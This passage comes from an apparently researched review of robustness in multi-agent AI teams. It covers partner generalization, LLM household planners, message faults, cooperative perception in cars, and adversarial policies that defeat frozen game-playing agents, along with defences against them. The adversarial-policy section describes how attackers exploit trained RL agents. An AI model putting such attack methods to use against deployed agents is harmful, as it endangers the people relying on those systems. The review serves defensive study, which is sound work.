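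| Training partners | With training partners | With the ten test partners |
|---|---|---|
| One learned partner | 98.5 | 50.9 |
| One scripted partner that always moves the same object | 91.2 | 50.4 |
| Two scripted partners, one for each object | – | 70.2 |
| Three: the same two and one that moves both objects | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| Four: the same three and one that moves nothing | – | 71.3 |
| Eight learned partners | 92.2 | 48.5 |

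A robot trained with a partner that always moves the same object can succeed by always fetching the other one. If a new partner also goes for the other one, nobody fetches the first. Training with a second scripted partner prevents this habit and raises success by 20 points, while adding a third and a fourth makes almost no further difference. Training with eight learned partners was no better than training with one. Puig and colleagues attribute this to the eight partners ending up behaving alike, despite starting from different random settings.

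The test success rate varied much more between partners for the robot trained with one learned partner (a standard deviation of 40 points) than for the robot trained with three scripted ones (7 points). The averages also overstate success with new partners, because each robot had already encountered about a third of the test partners. If the robot trained with one learned partner succeeded 98.5% of the time with the familiar third, it succeeded about 27% of the time with the rest. The same calculation gives 69% for the robot trained with three scripted partners.

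These robots all had perfect walking and grasping skills. When the robot trained with three partners used learned skills instead, its success rate with familiar partners fell from 77.8% to 42.0%. The switch to learned skills hurt its performance much more than unfamiliar partners did.

### People adapt to the robot

Puig and colleagues then had 30 people control the simulated person with a mouse and keyboard. Working alone, they took 1,253 steps on average to tidy up. They took 937 steps (25% fewer) with the robot trained with one learned partner, and 1,015 (19% fewer) with the robot trained with three scripted partners. Every episode succeeded. People were far more responsive to the robot than the simulated partners had been. They worked out which object it was going for and changed their own plan, or stepped aside to let it pass.

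The difference in speed between the two robots was not statistically significant, so this trial gives no evidence that varied training partners made the robot faster to work with. The robot trained with three partners moved more of the objects, 44% compared with 36%. Puig and colleagues note that the robots ranked in the same order on speed and share of the work with people as with simulated partners, and take this as a sign that the automatic test is informative. But two robots would rank in the same order half the time by chance. Their success rates differed by 21 points with simulated partners but were the same with people.

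### PARTNR: tasks described in words

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) tests cooperation on 100,000 household tasks described in ordinary language, set in 60 simulated homes with 5,819 different objects. Some tasks have a fixed order ("remove the candles before bringing the plates"), some require objects to be next to each other, and some include steps that only the human can do, such as washing dishes. A language model wrote the tasks and the programs that check them. The task and its program were both correct in about 83% of cases, so people checked all the tasks used for testing.

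The main planner is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, prompted to choose one action at a time, such as exploring a room or picking up an object. Chang and colleagues also tried adding an example of a similar solved task to the prompt, and fine-tuning a much smaller model on the large model's successful runs. In the tests with two separate planners, the prompted large model also controls the simulated human. All the planners except the scripted expert have to find the objects by exploring.

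| Planner | Success rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert that knows the task and the home | 84% | 1,261 |
| Large model, working alone | 73% | 2,519 |
| Large model, controlling both agents | 74% | 2,298 |
| Large model, separate planner for each agent | 73% | 3,295 |
| The same, with a solved example | 71% | 3,467 |
| Small fine-tuned model, separate planners | 70% | 3,229 |
| Large model, separate planners, learned skills | 57% | 6,495 |
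| The same, with learned perception as well | 30% | 12,491 |

Adding a second agent with its own planner left the success rate unchanged and raised the number of steps by 31%. When one planner controlled both agents, the pair was 9% faster than a single agent, so the extra steps come from not knowing what the partner will do next. Agents with separate planners often repeated work that the other had already done. Both planners ran on the same language model, but this did not give them a shared plan. The agents also had no way to send messages, and in *MECoBench*, teams without messages gained nothing from extra agents either.

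Learned skills and learned perception together lowered performance by 43 percentage points. The planners had trouble recovering from failed grasps and rarely corrected mistakes in labeling objects, such as a shelf labeled as a table.

People also worked faster with each other than with a model. In a trial with 129 participants, the results were:

| Team | Success rate | Steps | Share of the work done by the partner |
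|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and the small fine-tuned model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |
| A person and the large prompted model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |

A person working with the small model took 1.45 times as many steps as two people and 1.13 times as many as one person. With the large model, these ratios were 1.80 and 1.40. Chang and colleagues' headline figures, 1.5 and 1.1, therefore apply only to the small model. The small model answers 8.6 times faster than the large one, which probably matters when a person is working alongside it. Teams with the small model picked up their first object after 2,165 steps, compared with 2,459 for a person alone, so they must have lost time later in the task.

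In the Habitat 3.0 trial, by contrast, people worked faster with either robot. The tidying robots knew the positions of two objects and their destinations, whereas the models in *PARTNR* had to interpret a sentence, search the home and track what was already done. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may coordinate better, but in *CoCoBench* 2026 models still performed worse as teams grew.

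### Partners with different bodies

A new partner may also be shorter, stronger or stiffer than the old one. Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Bodies*, trained teams of simulated humanoids to carry a table to a target and put it down. The 320 training bodies vary in height, weight, strength and joints. Each agent runs a copy of the same policy, which receives a list of 62 numbers describing the agent's body and a similar list for each teammate. The success rate, averaged over teams of two, four and eight, was 93.0% with training bodies and 89.8% with new ones.

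The researchers then gave the trained agents wrong descriptions of their own bodies by adding noise to the numbers in those descriptions. The noise is measured in multiples of each number's standard deviation across the training bodies.

| Description each agent receives | Success, training bodies | Success, new bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 93.0% | 89.8% |
| Its own, with noise of 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.2% |
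| Its own, with noise of 0.5 | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Its own, with noise of 1.0 | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| A teammate's | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| That of the most dissimilar training body | 66.2% | 61.6% |

A teammate's description probably did so much more harm than noise because its errors all point towards the same wrong body, for example a taller and stronger one, while random errors partly cancel out. The size of the errors does not explain the difference, since two bodies picked at random typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on a given number, which is not much more than the strongest noise.

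Most of the harm probably comes from agents misjudging their own bodies. When Cao and colleagues retrained the policy without descriptions of teammates, it still succeeded 89.4% of the time with training bodies. When they removed all body descriptions, it succeeded 80.5% of the time, so a policy that relies on descriptions does worse when they are wrong than a policy trained without them.

As with partners, training on a wider variety of bodies helps up to a point. Teams of new bodies succeeded 78.0% of the time when the policy had trained on 20 bodies and 86.3% when it had trained on 80. The rate levelled off at 89.8% with 320 bodies and 89.5% with 640, though all these policies trained for the same length of time.

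Cao and colleagues also changed the size of a team mid-task. In one demonstration, a fourth agent joined three that were already carrying a table. In another, one of five carriers let go and left. Both teams delivered the table without a fall. But the newcomer ran the same policy as the others and so shared their conventions, which makes this an easier test than cross-play with an agent that learned to carry tables in a different team.

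## What happens to a team when sensing, actions or messages fail?

Teams that do a task well without faults usually cope well with mild ones, but this link weakens as faults become more severe. A team that withstands one kind of fault may collapse under another. A false or outdated message can do more harm than a missing one, and can make an agent perform worse than it would alone.

### 3,060 teams in 27 conditions

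In 2025, Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. They compared 34 versions of the teams, which differed in training settings such as the learning rate, and used five random seeds for each version and task, for a total of 3,060 teams. They scored every team in 27 conditions: one without any disturbance, 13 during a disturbance, and 13 after a disturbance had ended. This gave 82,620 experiments.

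All 27 conditions are simulated, although the paper calls its environments "real-world". Twelve of the 18 tasks involve robots. In six, two robot hands, each with 24 degrees of freedom, push a block, stack two blocks or throw an object from one hand to the other. In the other six, small quadrotor drones fly to their goals, sometimes among obstacles or through an oncoming group of drones. The simulated hands and drones imitate real hardware, and policies trained in these simulators can run on physical robots.

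The agents in the remaining six tasks control traffic signals, the speeds of cars in a line, or the voltage of a power grid. These simulations draw on real data, but Li and colleagues left out the one traffic task that copies a real city's streets, those of Monaco, because its agents differ in what they observe and do. The study's main statistics pool all 18 tasks, a third of which involve no robots.

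### One agent or all of them, at random or on purpose

Six of the 13 disturbances change what the agents observe, six change their actions, and one changes the environment, for instance by adding obstacles. The disturbances of observations and actions can be random, greedy or learned. For observations, the greedy kind picks at each step the false reading ŝ, within a size limit, that most changes the agent's choice of action:

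max over ŝ of D( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

Here s is the true reading, π(·|s) is the probability of each action after that reading, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The largest change of action isn't always the most harmful, since a drone that swerves may still avoid every obstacle. For actions, the greedy kind picks the action with the lowest estimated future reward. If the algorithm doesn't estimate future reward, the greedy kind picks the action the agent was least likely to choose. The learned kind is a second policy trained to reduce the team's reward over the whole episode.

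Li and colleagues apply each of these either weakly to every agent (ε = 0.1) or more strongly to a single agent (ε = 0.2). For actions, an affected agent follows a mixture of its own policy π and the disturbed policy π̂:

π′ = (1 − ε) π + ε π̂

With two agents, the weak disturbance of everyone and the strong disturbance of one agent both affect 0.2 actions per step on average, but only the first can affect both agents at once, which it does in 1% of steps. With eight agents, the weak disturbance affects 0.8 actions per step, four times as many as the strong one, so the two settings are harder to compare in larger teams. The learned disturbance of one agent's actions may be harsher still. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.2 in their main text but to 1 in their appendix, and a value of 1 would give the attacker full control of its agent.

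### Good teamwork protects against mild faults

Li and colleagues tested whether good teams are also robust by correlating the teams' rewards without disturbances with their rewards under each disturbance. The correlation was high for disturbances that did little damage and fell steadily as the damage grew. This trend was strong, with a correlation coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. A developer who expects slight sensor noise can therefore concentrate on training the team that performs best without disturbances, but that team may not be the best under a severe fault.

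Even the high correlations under mild disturbances may be somewhat inflated. The 34 versions include some with poor training settings, and a team that never learned to stack blocks will fail with or without noise. Including such teams raises the correlation but doesn't help a developer choose between two competent teams.

None of the three algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO) was significantly more robust overall. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with disturbed observations. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so its teams regularly practise correcting wrong moves, whereas the policies of MAPPO and HAPPO become more predictable as training goes on. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage with disturbed observations to a central critic, a network that evaluates the whole team's situation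 during training. MADDPG normally has a central critic too, so this can't be the full explanation.

Li and colleagues found that scores under two different disturbances of observations were closely correlated, but these scores were much less closely correlated with scores under a disturbance of actions or the environment. Correlations were also weaker between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents. They call these groups "uncorrelated", which is too strong, because their test only shows that correlations are lower between groups than within them.

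The evidence comparing one agent with all agents is also fairly weak. For robustness, the p-value is about 0.04, and the test's degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs. Some pairs must have been counted more than once, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Earlier work suggests the same. Li and colleagues cite M3DDPG, a training method whose teams withstand small disturbances to every agent but fail when a large one hits a single agent. Teams trained with another method, EIR-MAPPO, withstand disturbed actions but not disturbed observations. This difference makes sense for a pair of drones. If a gust moves one of them, both can detect its new position and steer accordingly. If a drone misreads its own position, it steers to the wrong place, and training with gusts does not teach it to allow for sensor errors.

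### Withstanding a fault and recovering from it

Two drone tasks show how a team can be robust without being resilient, or the reverse. In one, the team is resilient but not robust. Two drones must fly to separate goals while a greedy disturbance slightly alters what both of them observe. They get close to their goals but can't hold their positions, because the false readings keep pushing them away. Once the disturbance stops, they fly to their goals as well as they do in the clean condition.

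In the other task, two drones share a goal in a space with obstacles, and the disturbance adds more and larger obstacles. The drones still reach the goal, with minor collisions, so the team is robust. To test resilience, Li and colleagues then started the drones from a state that the disturbance had produced and removed the extra obstacles. That state was close to the goal, whereas the drones normally start far away. One drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and neither could settle. (The headings in the paper's appendix have the labels for these two cases swapped.)

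Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to state aliasing, in which two situations look alike to the agent but need different actions. A drone close to its goal saw something similar to what it had seen in training and responded as it had learned to, although it needed a gentler approach. These drones started the resilience test near the goal because they had coped with the extra obstacles, and they did badly because they had never started so close. A low resilience score can therefore come from an unfamiliar starting position as well as from lasting damage.

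### Six ways for messages to fail

None of the 13 disturbances is a fault in the messages between agents. Bansal and Gangwani test such faults in *AgentComm-Bench*, where four agents work on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. There are three tasks:

- In navigation, a coordinator sends each agent three waypoints in turn, and the agents have 50 steps to reach them.
- In search, the coordinator sends each agent to four zones to look for 20 hidden targets, which an agent finds only by standing on the same square.
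- In perception, each agent detects objects in its own quarter of the surroundings and shares a map of them with the others.

The table shows results at each fault's highest severity for teams that send every message once. The perception score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of reported objects that exist and R is the share of existing objects that the team reports.

| Fault | Waypoints reached | Perception score |
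|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 95.8 |
| Messages arrive 500 ms late | 65.8% | 95.8 |
| Clocks differ by up to 10 steps | 52.2% | 95.8 |
| 40% of observations are false | about 49% | 14.0 |
| 80% of messages vanish | 10.0% | 95.8 |
| Bandwidth falls to zero | 3.6% | 95.8 |
| Memory of teammates is 20 steps old | 2.5% | 14.0 |

The 49% figure follows from the average loss that Bansal and Gangwani report for the six faults, but it conflicts with their appendix, where they say this loss is above 90%.

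The navigating agents depend on messages for their targets, so every fault worsens their performance. With stale memory, they do slightly worse than the 3.6% that agents reach by wandering at random.

In the search task, stale information is worse than none. Agents find 26.8% of the targets with working messages and 20.7% without messages. Stale memory cuts the 26.8% by 67.7%, to about 8.7%, possibly because outdated assignments keep sending agents to zones they have already searched, while agents that wander at random keep reaching new squares.

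### Sending every message twice

Bansal and Gangwani propose sending each message twice so that fewer are lost. If each copy is lost independently with probability p, both are lost with probability p². When 80% of transmissions fail, both copies are lost 64% of the time, so the share of messages that get through rises from 20% to 36%. At this loss rate, waypoint completion rises from 10.0% to 21.9%.

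The gain in delivered messages is p − p² = p(1 − p). It is largest, at 25 percentage points, when half the messages are lost, and small when almost all messages arrive anyway or both copies are usually lost. The researchers also tested the remedy with bursts of losses, and with half-length messages, two of which use no more bandwidth than one normal message. The table shows the percentage of waypoints reached.

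| Losses | Messages | None lost | 40% lost | 80% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One copy | 96.7 | 55.0 | 10.0 |
| Independent | Two copies | 96.7 | 86.1 | 21.9 |
| In bursts | One copy | 96.7 | 58.3 | 8.3 |
| In bursts | Two copies | 96.7 | 68.3 | 17.5 |
| Independent | Two copies of half length | 34.2 | 31.9 | 11.4 |

When messages are lost in bursts, sending each message twice helps less because both copies tend to fall in the same burst. During a burst, 95% of messages are lost, and a second copy lowers the loss rate only to about 90%. Sending the copies some time apart would probably help more, but the later copy would be older when it arrived.

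The poor result with half-length messages comes mainly from how the benchmark encodes a waypoint. A message is a list of 400 numbers, one for each square, with a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Cutting it in half removes every target in the second half of the grid. At 32 bits per number, the full list takes 12,800 bits, although 9 bits are enough to identify one of 400 squares. A real team that sent coordinates could repeat each waypoint many times in the same number of bits.

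Memory might help the navigating agents more than a second copy. Their results suggest they make progress only on steps when a message arrives, which is about 10 of their 50 steps when 80% of messages are lost. But a waypoint stays the same until the agent reaches it, so an agent that remembered its last instruction would need only one message per waypoint. It would wait about four extra steps for each message and could travel the rest of the time. Bansal and Gangwani describe their two-copy method as falling back on the last message received, but if the navigating agents did this, completion at 80% loss should be far above 21.9%.

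### Why false messages do more damage than lost ones

In the perception task, each agent's map has a 1 for every square where it has detected an object and a 0 elsewhere. The team combines the maps by taking the highest value for each square. A lost message can therefore remove an object from the combined map only if no other agent has detected it. But a false 1 from one agent stays on the map even if every other agent reports 0.

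The score of 14.0 shows how far this goes. There are 30 objects on 400 squares. A map that reported an object on every square would find all of them (R = 1), but only 7.5% of its reports would be right (P = 0.075), which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.075 × 1 / (0.075 + 1) = 0.14

This matches the measured score, so the false reports have apparently filled the whole map. That also explains why false observations and stale memory give the same score, and why memory 4 steps old does as much damage as memory 20 steps old. Bansal and Gangwani tried giving older messages less weight, but this changed nothing because taking the highest value ignores the weights.

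A majority vote would remove most false reports, but it would also delete objects that only one agent can see, and those objects are the main reason to share maps. Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent from merging messages when their quality drops. The agent would need a way to recognise bad messages.

Household robots that communicate in words run the same risk, as the false announcements in *MECoBench* showed. *LLawCo* (2026) adds a Talk action to the *PARTNR* tasks. It broadcasts each message to every other agent, so one false report would reach the whole team at once.

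*AgentComm-Bench* shows how these failures arise, but its percentages are weak evidence about real teams. The agents have no cameras and no bodies that could collide, and they follow fixed rules instead of learned policies. Each result comes from 30 episodes with four agents. Agents in the perception task do just as well without messages, which explains why losing them does no harm. A fairer test needs a task in which sharing information helps and false reports can be believable.

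### Cars that share what they see

Research on connected cars offers such a test. A car can detect a pedestrian behind a lorry if another car on the far side shares what its cameras see. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses OPV2V, a simulated dataset in which each car has four cameras. The cars share learned features, arranged as a map seen from above, and the receiving car combines them with its own. The researchers degraded only the other cars' images. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100 that counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of the total area they cover.

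| Partners' cameras | Moderate fault | Severe fault |
|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 53.00 | 42.37 |
| Partly covered | 46.99 | 39.92 |
| Motion blur | 42.53 | 36.48 |
| Fog | 38.85 | 37.25 |

When all cameras work, the car scores 38.31 without partners and 56.81 with them, so cooperation adds 18.5 points. Moderate fog on the partners' cameras removes almost all of this benefit. With severe fog or motion blur, the car scores one or two points lower than it does without partners. That gap is small for a single network, so the safest conclusion is that badly fogged partners don't help. They do far less damage than false reports in *AgentComm-Bench*, probably because the network has learned how much weight to give each part of the shared map.

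Test-time normalization, a common repair for degraded images, can worsen detection by a car whose own images are clear. It rescales the features inside the network so that their average and spread match what later layers expect. If the network calculates one average for all cars, the partners' foggy images shift the average for the clear car too. That car's detection score from its own cameras alone then falls from 38.31 to between 31.63 and 34.73, depending on the partner's fault. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rescaled the partners' features separately and left the clear car's alone, the combined score in severe fog rose from 37.25 to 51.98. When something covered half of each partner's image, the same method lowered the score from 39.92 to 35.63, because rescaling can't restore the missing half.

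When the receiving car's cameras had the same fault as its partners' cameras, the combined score without any repair fell sharply, to between 0.66 and 11.45. Tests in which only a partner has a fault therefore provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in weather that affects all of them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the method on DAIR-V2X-C, a dataset of real recordings in which a car cooperates with a roadside camera. The car scored 10.83 with clean images from the camera, 1.50 with severe artificial fog added to them, and 1.65 without the camera. As in the simulation, a badly fogged partner was no better than no partner, but they point out that scores this low can only confirm the direction of the effect.

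### Late and misplaced messages

An accurate message can also be out of date by the time it arrives. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.2 metres, roughly its own length. Errors in the sender's position or heading also misplace objects, and a heading error of 0.9 degrees makes an object 70 metres away appear about 1.1 metres to one side. In either case, the receiving car may see both a real vehicle and a "ghost" of it in the wrong place.

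*CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested message delay and position error together on OPV2V and on V2V4Real, a dataset of real recordings. In the "mostly delay" setting, messages are 300 ms late and typical errors are 0.3 metres and 0.3 degrees. In the "mostly position" setting, messages are 100 ms late and typical errors are 0.9 metres and 0.9 degrees. The cars use laser scanners, so the scores are higher than those of the camera-only cars above.

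| Method | Simulated: clean | Simulated: mostly delay | Simulated: mostly position | Real: clean | Real: mostly delay | Real: mostly position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | 96.6 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 58.3 | 51.3 |
| ERMVP | 96.6 | 47.9 | 63.6 | 78.4 | 59.8 | 51.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 95.7 | 68.6 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 59.8 | 51.9 |
| CoST | 97.2 | 42.6 | 51.0 | 74.1 | 58.0 | 49.5 |
| CoAnchor | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 77.7 | 66.7 | 67.8 |

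A car on its own scores about 84.5 in the simulated data and 62.2 in the real data. Three of the four older methods score lower than this in both settings, and the fourth, CoAlign, does so in one. In those cases, the cars would have done better working alone. CoST has the best score in simulation without disturbances, but the worst score in every test with them.

In simulation, each of the four older methods does worse when the error is mostly delay than when it is mostly position, but the reverse is true on real recordings. An engineer who relied on the simulated results would work on delay first and might leave the larger real problem, position error, unsolved.

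Li, Lin and colleagues ran all the older methods themselves to compare them with their own, and the developers of those methods might have got better results. *CoST* (2025) reports that its method was more accurate than the others at every delay tested, up to 500 ms. It describes position errors as a separate test, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse when delays and position errors occur together. A method designed for late messages can also keep its losses small. In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026), irregular delays of 500 ms lowered two methods' scores by only 2.9 and 5.8 points on real recordings.

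Tests of lost messages are harder to compare because researchers simulate losses differently. *LR-V2X* (2026) removes parts of the shared map, independently or in bursts. *Select2Drive* (2025) replaces the lost features with random values, which is closer to a false message than to a missing one. A method could therefore do well in one test and badly in the other.

### When the car acts on old information

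Most of these tests use recorded drives, in which a missed pedestrian lowers the score but doesn't change where the car goes. *SWIFT* (2026) instead tested delay with a single car driving in the CARLA simulator. The car chose its steering, throttle and brakes from delayed camera images, and kept following its previous command until the next one was ready. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, was 75.62 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.24 with 500 ms and 11.32 with 1,000 ms. At the longest delay, it completed fewer than 1% of routes successfully.

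The delay also set how often the car made decisions. At 1,000 ms, it decided only once per second, so the low score reflects infrequent decisions as well as old images. The car had no partners, and all its information was late. If a car received late messages from partners but current images from its own cameras, its score would probably drop less.

*DH-VLM* (2026) relies on up-to-date cameras. Its car receives guidance from roadside equipment, but drives with its own onboard model when the guidance is missing or more than 500 ms late. The paper reports stable planning over a wide range of delays and loss rates. This kind of rule checks only when guidance arrives, so it doesn't protect the car from false guidance that arrives on time.

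## What can a deliberately hostile agent do?

A hostile agent can defeat a well-trained one just by moving its own body, within the rules, in ways that lead the other agent into mistakes. Researchers call the hostile agent an adversarial policy and its target the victim. In one simulated contest, an adversarial policy that never stood up stopped a humanoid runner in 86% of games, while an ordinary opponent stopped it in 47%. An adversarial policy needs no access to the victim's sensors, messages or code, whereas attacks that use learned worst-case noise or misleading phrases in instructions need access to the victim's inputs.

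### How the attacker learns

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. If the victim's policy no longer changes after training, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The transition probabilities are then fixed and depend only on the game and the victim's policy, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network, but it does need to play many games against the victim.

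In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue that it is realistic to assume the victim's policy is fixed. Developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But a frozen model cannot adapt while an attacker trains against it.

Self-play does not necessarily rule out such attacks, even though each agent has practised against an opponent that was trying to beat it. It would if training reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. When one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can push an equilibrium policy below a guaranteed average result. But *SUB-PLAY* (2024) points out that self-play does not guarantee an equilibrium within finite training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back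 to rock.

An attack of this kind is tailored to one victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) also uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why. An attacker facing a victim that always plays rock soon learns to play paper and wins every time, but it loses every time if the victim then switches to scissors.

### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea in four games in the MuJoCo physics engine. In *Kick and Defend*, one humanoid takes a penalty and the other keeps goal. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other two games are sumo contests, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each agent senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

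The victims came from an earlier project, which had trained them by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In the penalty and running games, the attackers never learned to stand. They lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the victims stumbled or kicked badly. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded some victims by replacing the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They also retrained some victims. The table shows how often the blocker won *You Shall Not Pass*:

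| Runner | Ordinary blocker | Original attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded to its opponent | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against the attacker and the ordinary blocker | 57% | about 10% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent made it much worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker must therefore have won by influencing what the runner observed, since the attacker's body was just as much in the way when the runner could not see it. These agents also cannot be ranked in a single order of strength, because the attacker beats the original runner, the blinded runner beats the attacker, and the original runner does better than the blinded one against ordinary blockers.

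The attacker won by finding particular positions that disrupt the runner. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo. The attacker also barely needed to watch the runner. When Bui and colleagues later blinded the blockers instead, an ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, while an attacker trained by Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56% to 48%.

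The same method scored 86% in one paper and 56% in the other. One likely reason is that Gleave and colleagues report the best of five attackers for each victim. A failed attack is weak evidence that a victim is robust, because another training run may produce a better attacker. Bui and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding a network that predicts the victim's next action. The new attack's win rate in humanoid sumo was 72%, compared with 22% for the older method.

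### Does a more detailed view make a victim easier to attack?

Sumo limits the attacker because a wrestler that falls over loses. Gleave and colleagues' humanoid attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of falling. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. But the attackers trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents. Attackers did much worse against the ants.

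Gleave and colleagues attribute the difference between humanoids and ants to how much of the victim's input the attacker controls. The victim's input includes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and 15 for an ant's. But a four-legged body is probably also harder to topple, and Bui and colleagues note that an ant can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground. Comparing the two bodies can't show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

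Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner test using the game *Simple Push*, where one agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other must work it out by watching. The usual attack failed. The researchers then let each agent send the other symbols that had no effect on the game or the score. The attack succeeded with 50 or more possible symbols but failed with fewer than 25. The best policy would ignore the symbols, so the extra input only added a way to confuse the victim.

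These weaknesses also occur in agents that beat the best human players. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) cites attackers that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program. *SUB-PLAY* cites a success rate of over 77% for attacks on Go programs of this type, perhaps from a different version of the experiment. Human amateurs easily beat the attackers.

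### Defences

Retraining the victim against an attacker protects it from that attacker but not from a newly trained one. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the retrained runners lost to the original attacker only about 10% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against these runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path, so the retraining had apparently removed the earlier confusion but left the runners vulnerable to other attacks. A runner retrained only against the attacker also lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker.

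Bui and colleagues report better results after retraining victims against a mixture of their stronger attacker and an ordinary opponent. The runner's win rate rose from 33% to 88% against that attacker and from 62% to 72% against an ordinary blocker. However, the attacker had trained against the original runner, and Gleave and colleagues' retrained runners would have passed the same test. The test therefore does not show how the retrained runner would fare against a new attacker trained against it.

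Czempin and Gleave tested their defence against newly trained attackers. The defence trains a victim against a population of opponents that start from different random settings, much as other researchers train cooperative agents with varied partners. In *Laser Tag*, a grid game in which two players tag each other with light beams, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform one trained with 80 opponents. Because every opponent trains for as long as the victim, using 80 opponents multiplies the defender's computation by 81 while roughly doubling the attacker's.

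The benefit in *Laser Tag* also depends on how long the attacker trains. Attackers that trained for 50 million steps beat the population-trained victims on average, while attackers of self-play victims got worse after about 20 million. With that larger budget, the self-play victims looked more robust, possibly only because training against them was unstable. In *Simple Push*, two opponents were enough to make the victim clearly more robust, and sixteen were no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few broad strategies, so a small population covers them.

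Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, train the victim and attacker together but at different speeds. They define the exploitability of a victim policy πᵥ as

Expl(πᵥ) = − min V(πᵥ, πₐ)

where V is the victim's expected reward and the minimum is over all the attacker's policies πₐ. The attacker learns much faster, so at each moment it is close to the best attack on the current victim. The victim then takes a small step to improve its result against that attack. If both learn at the same speed, they can chase each other in circles as in rock-paper-scissors.

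Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure brings the victim's average exploitability arbitrarily close to its minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The proof covers policies stored as a table with an entry for each state and action, and a policy for a humanoid with continuous joint angles can't be stored that way. The guaranteed learning is also very slow, because halving the remaining error requires dividing the victim's learning rate in the proof by 256.

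The method has no such guarantee with neural networks, but it also helped in RoboSumo, a set of simulated wrestling games. Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished victims. Victims trained at two speeds were harder to exploit than those from ordinary self-play, training against a mixture of past opponents, or joint training at a single speed.

All these tests have one attacker and one victim. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers settings with more agents, where the attack comes through one that is not the victim's direct opponent. Simple retraining was a poor defence. PATROL, a more elaborate method, worked when there was one attacker and one victim with opposite goals and the defender already knew about the attacker's agent. A defence against tampered inputs had no effect, as expected, since the victim's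 sensor readings were accurate.

### Searching for situations in which a team errs

Training an attacker usually reveals one weakness at a time. MADRID, a method by Samvelyan and colleagues, instead searches for many different situations in which a trained team makes avoidable mistakes. They applied it to TiZero, a team of ten agents trained for 45 days in Google Research Football, a physics-based simulator of eleven-a-side football. The agents control the outfield players, and the game's built-in program controls the goalkeeper.

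MADRID describes a situation by the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. It compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple scripted teams. The measure of a mistake is regret, the difference between the best possible result and the result TiZero gets. Nobody knows the best possible result, so MADRID uses a reference policy in its place:

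regret ≈ V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if neither happens within 128 steps. In the first term, the reference policy replaces one of the two TiZero teams, starting from the same positions. The regret is 1 if the reference policy scores where TiZero neither scores nor concedes, and 2 if it scores where TiZero concedes. Subtracting TiZero's own result separates bad decisions from positions in which any team would concede.

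The search keeps an archive that divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, with a separate set of cells for each reference policy. After filling some cells with random situations, it repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
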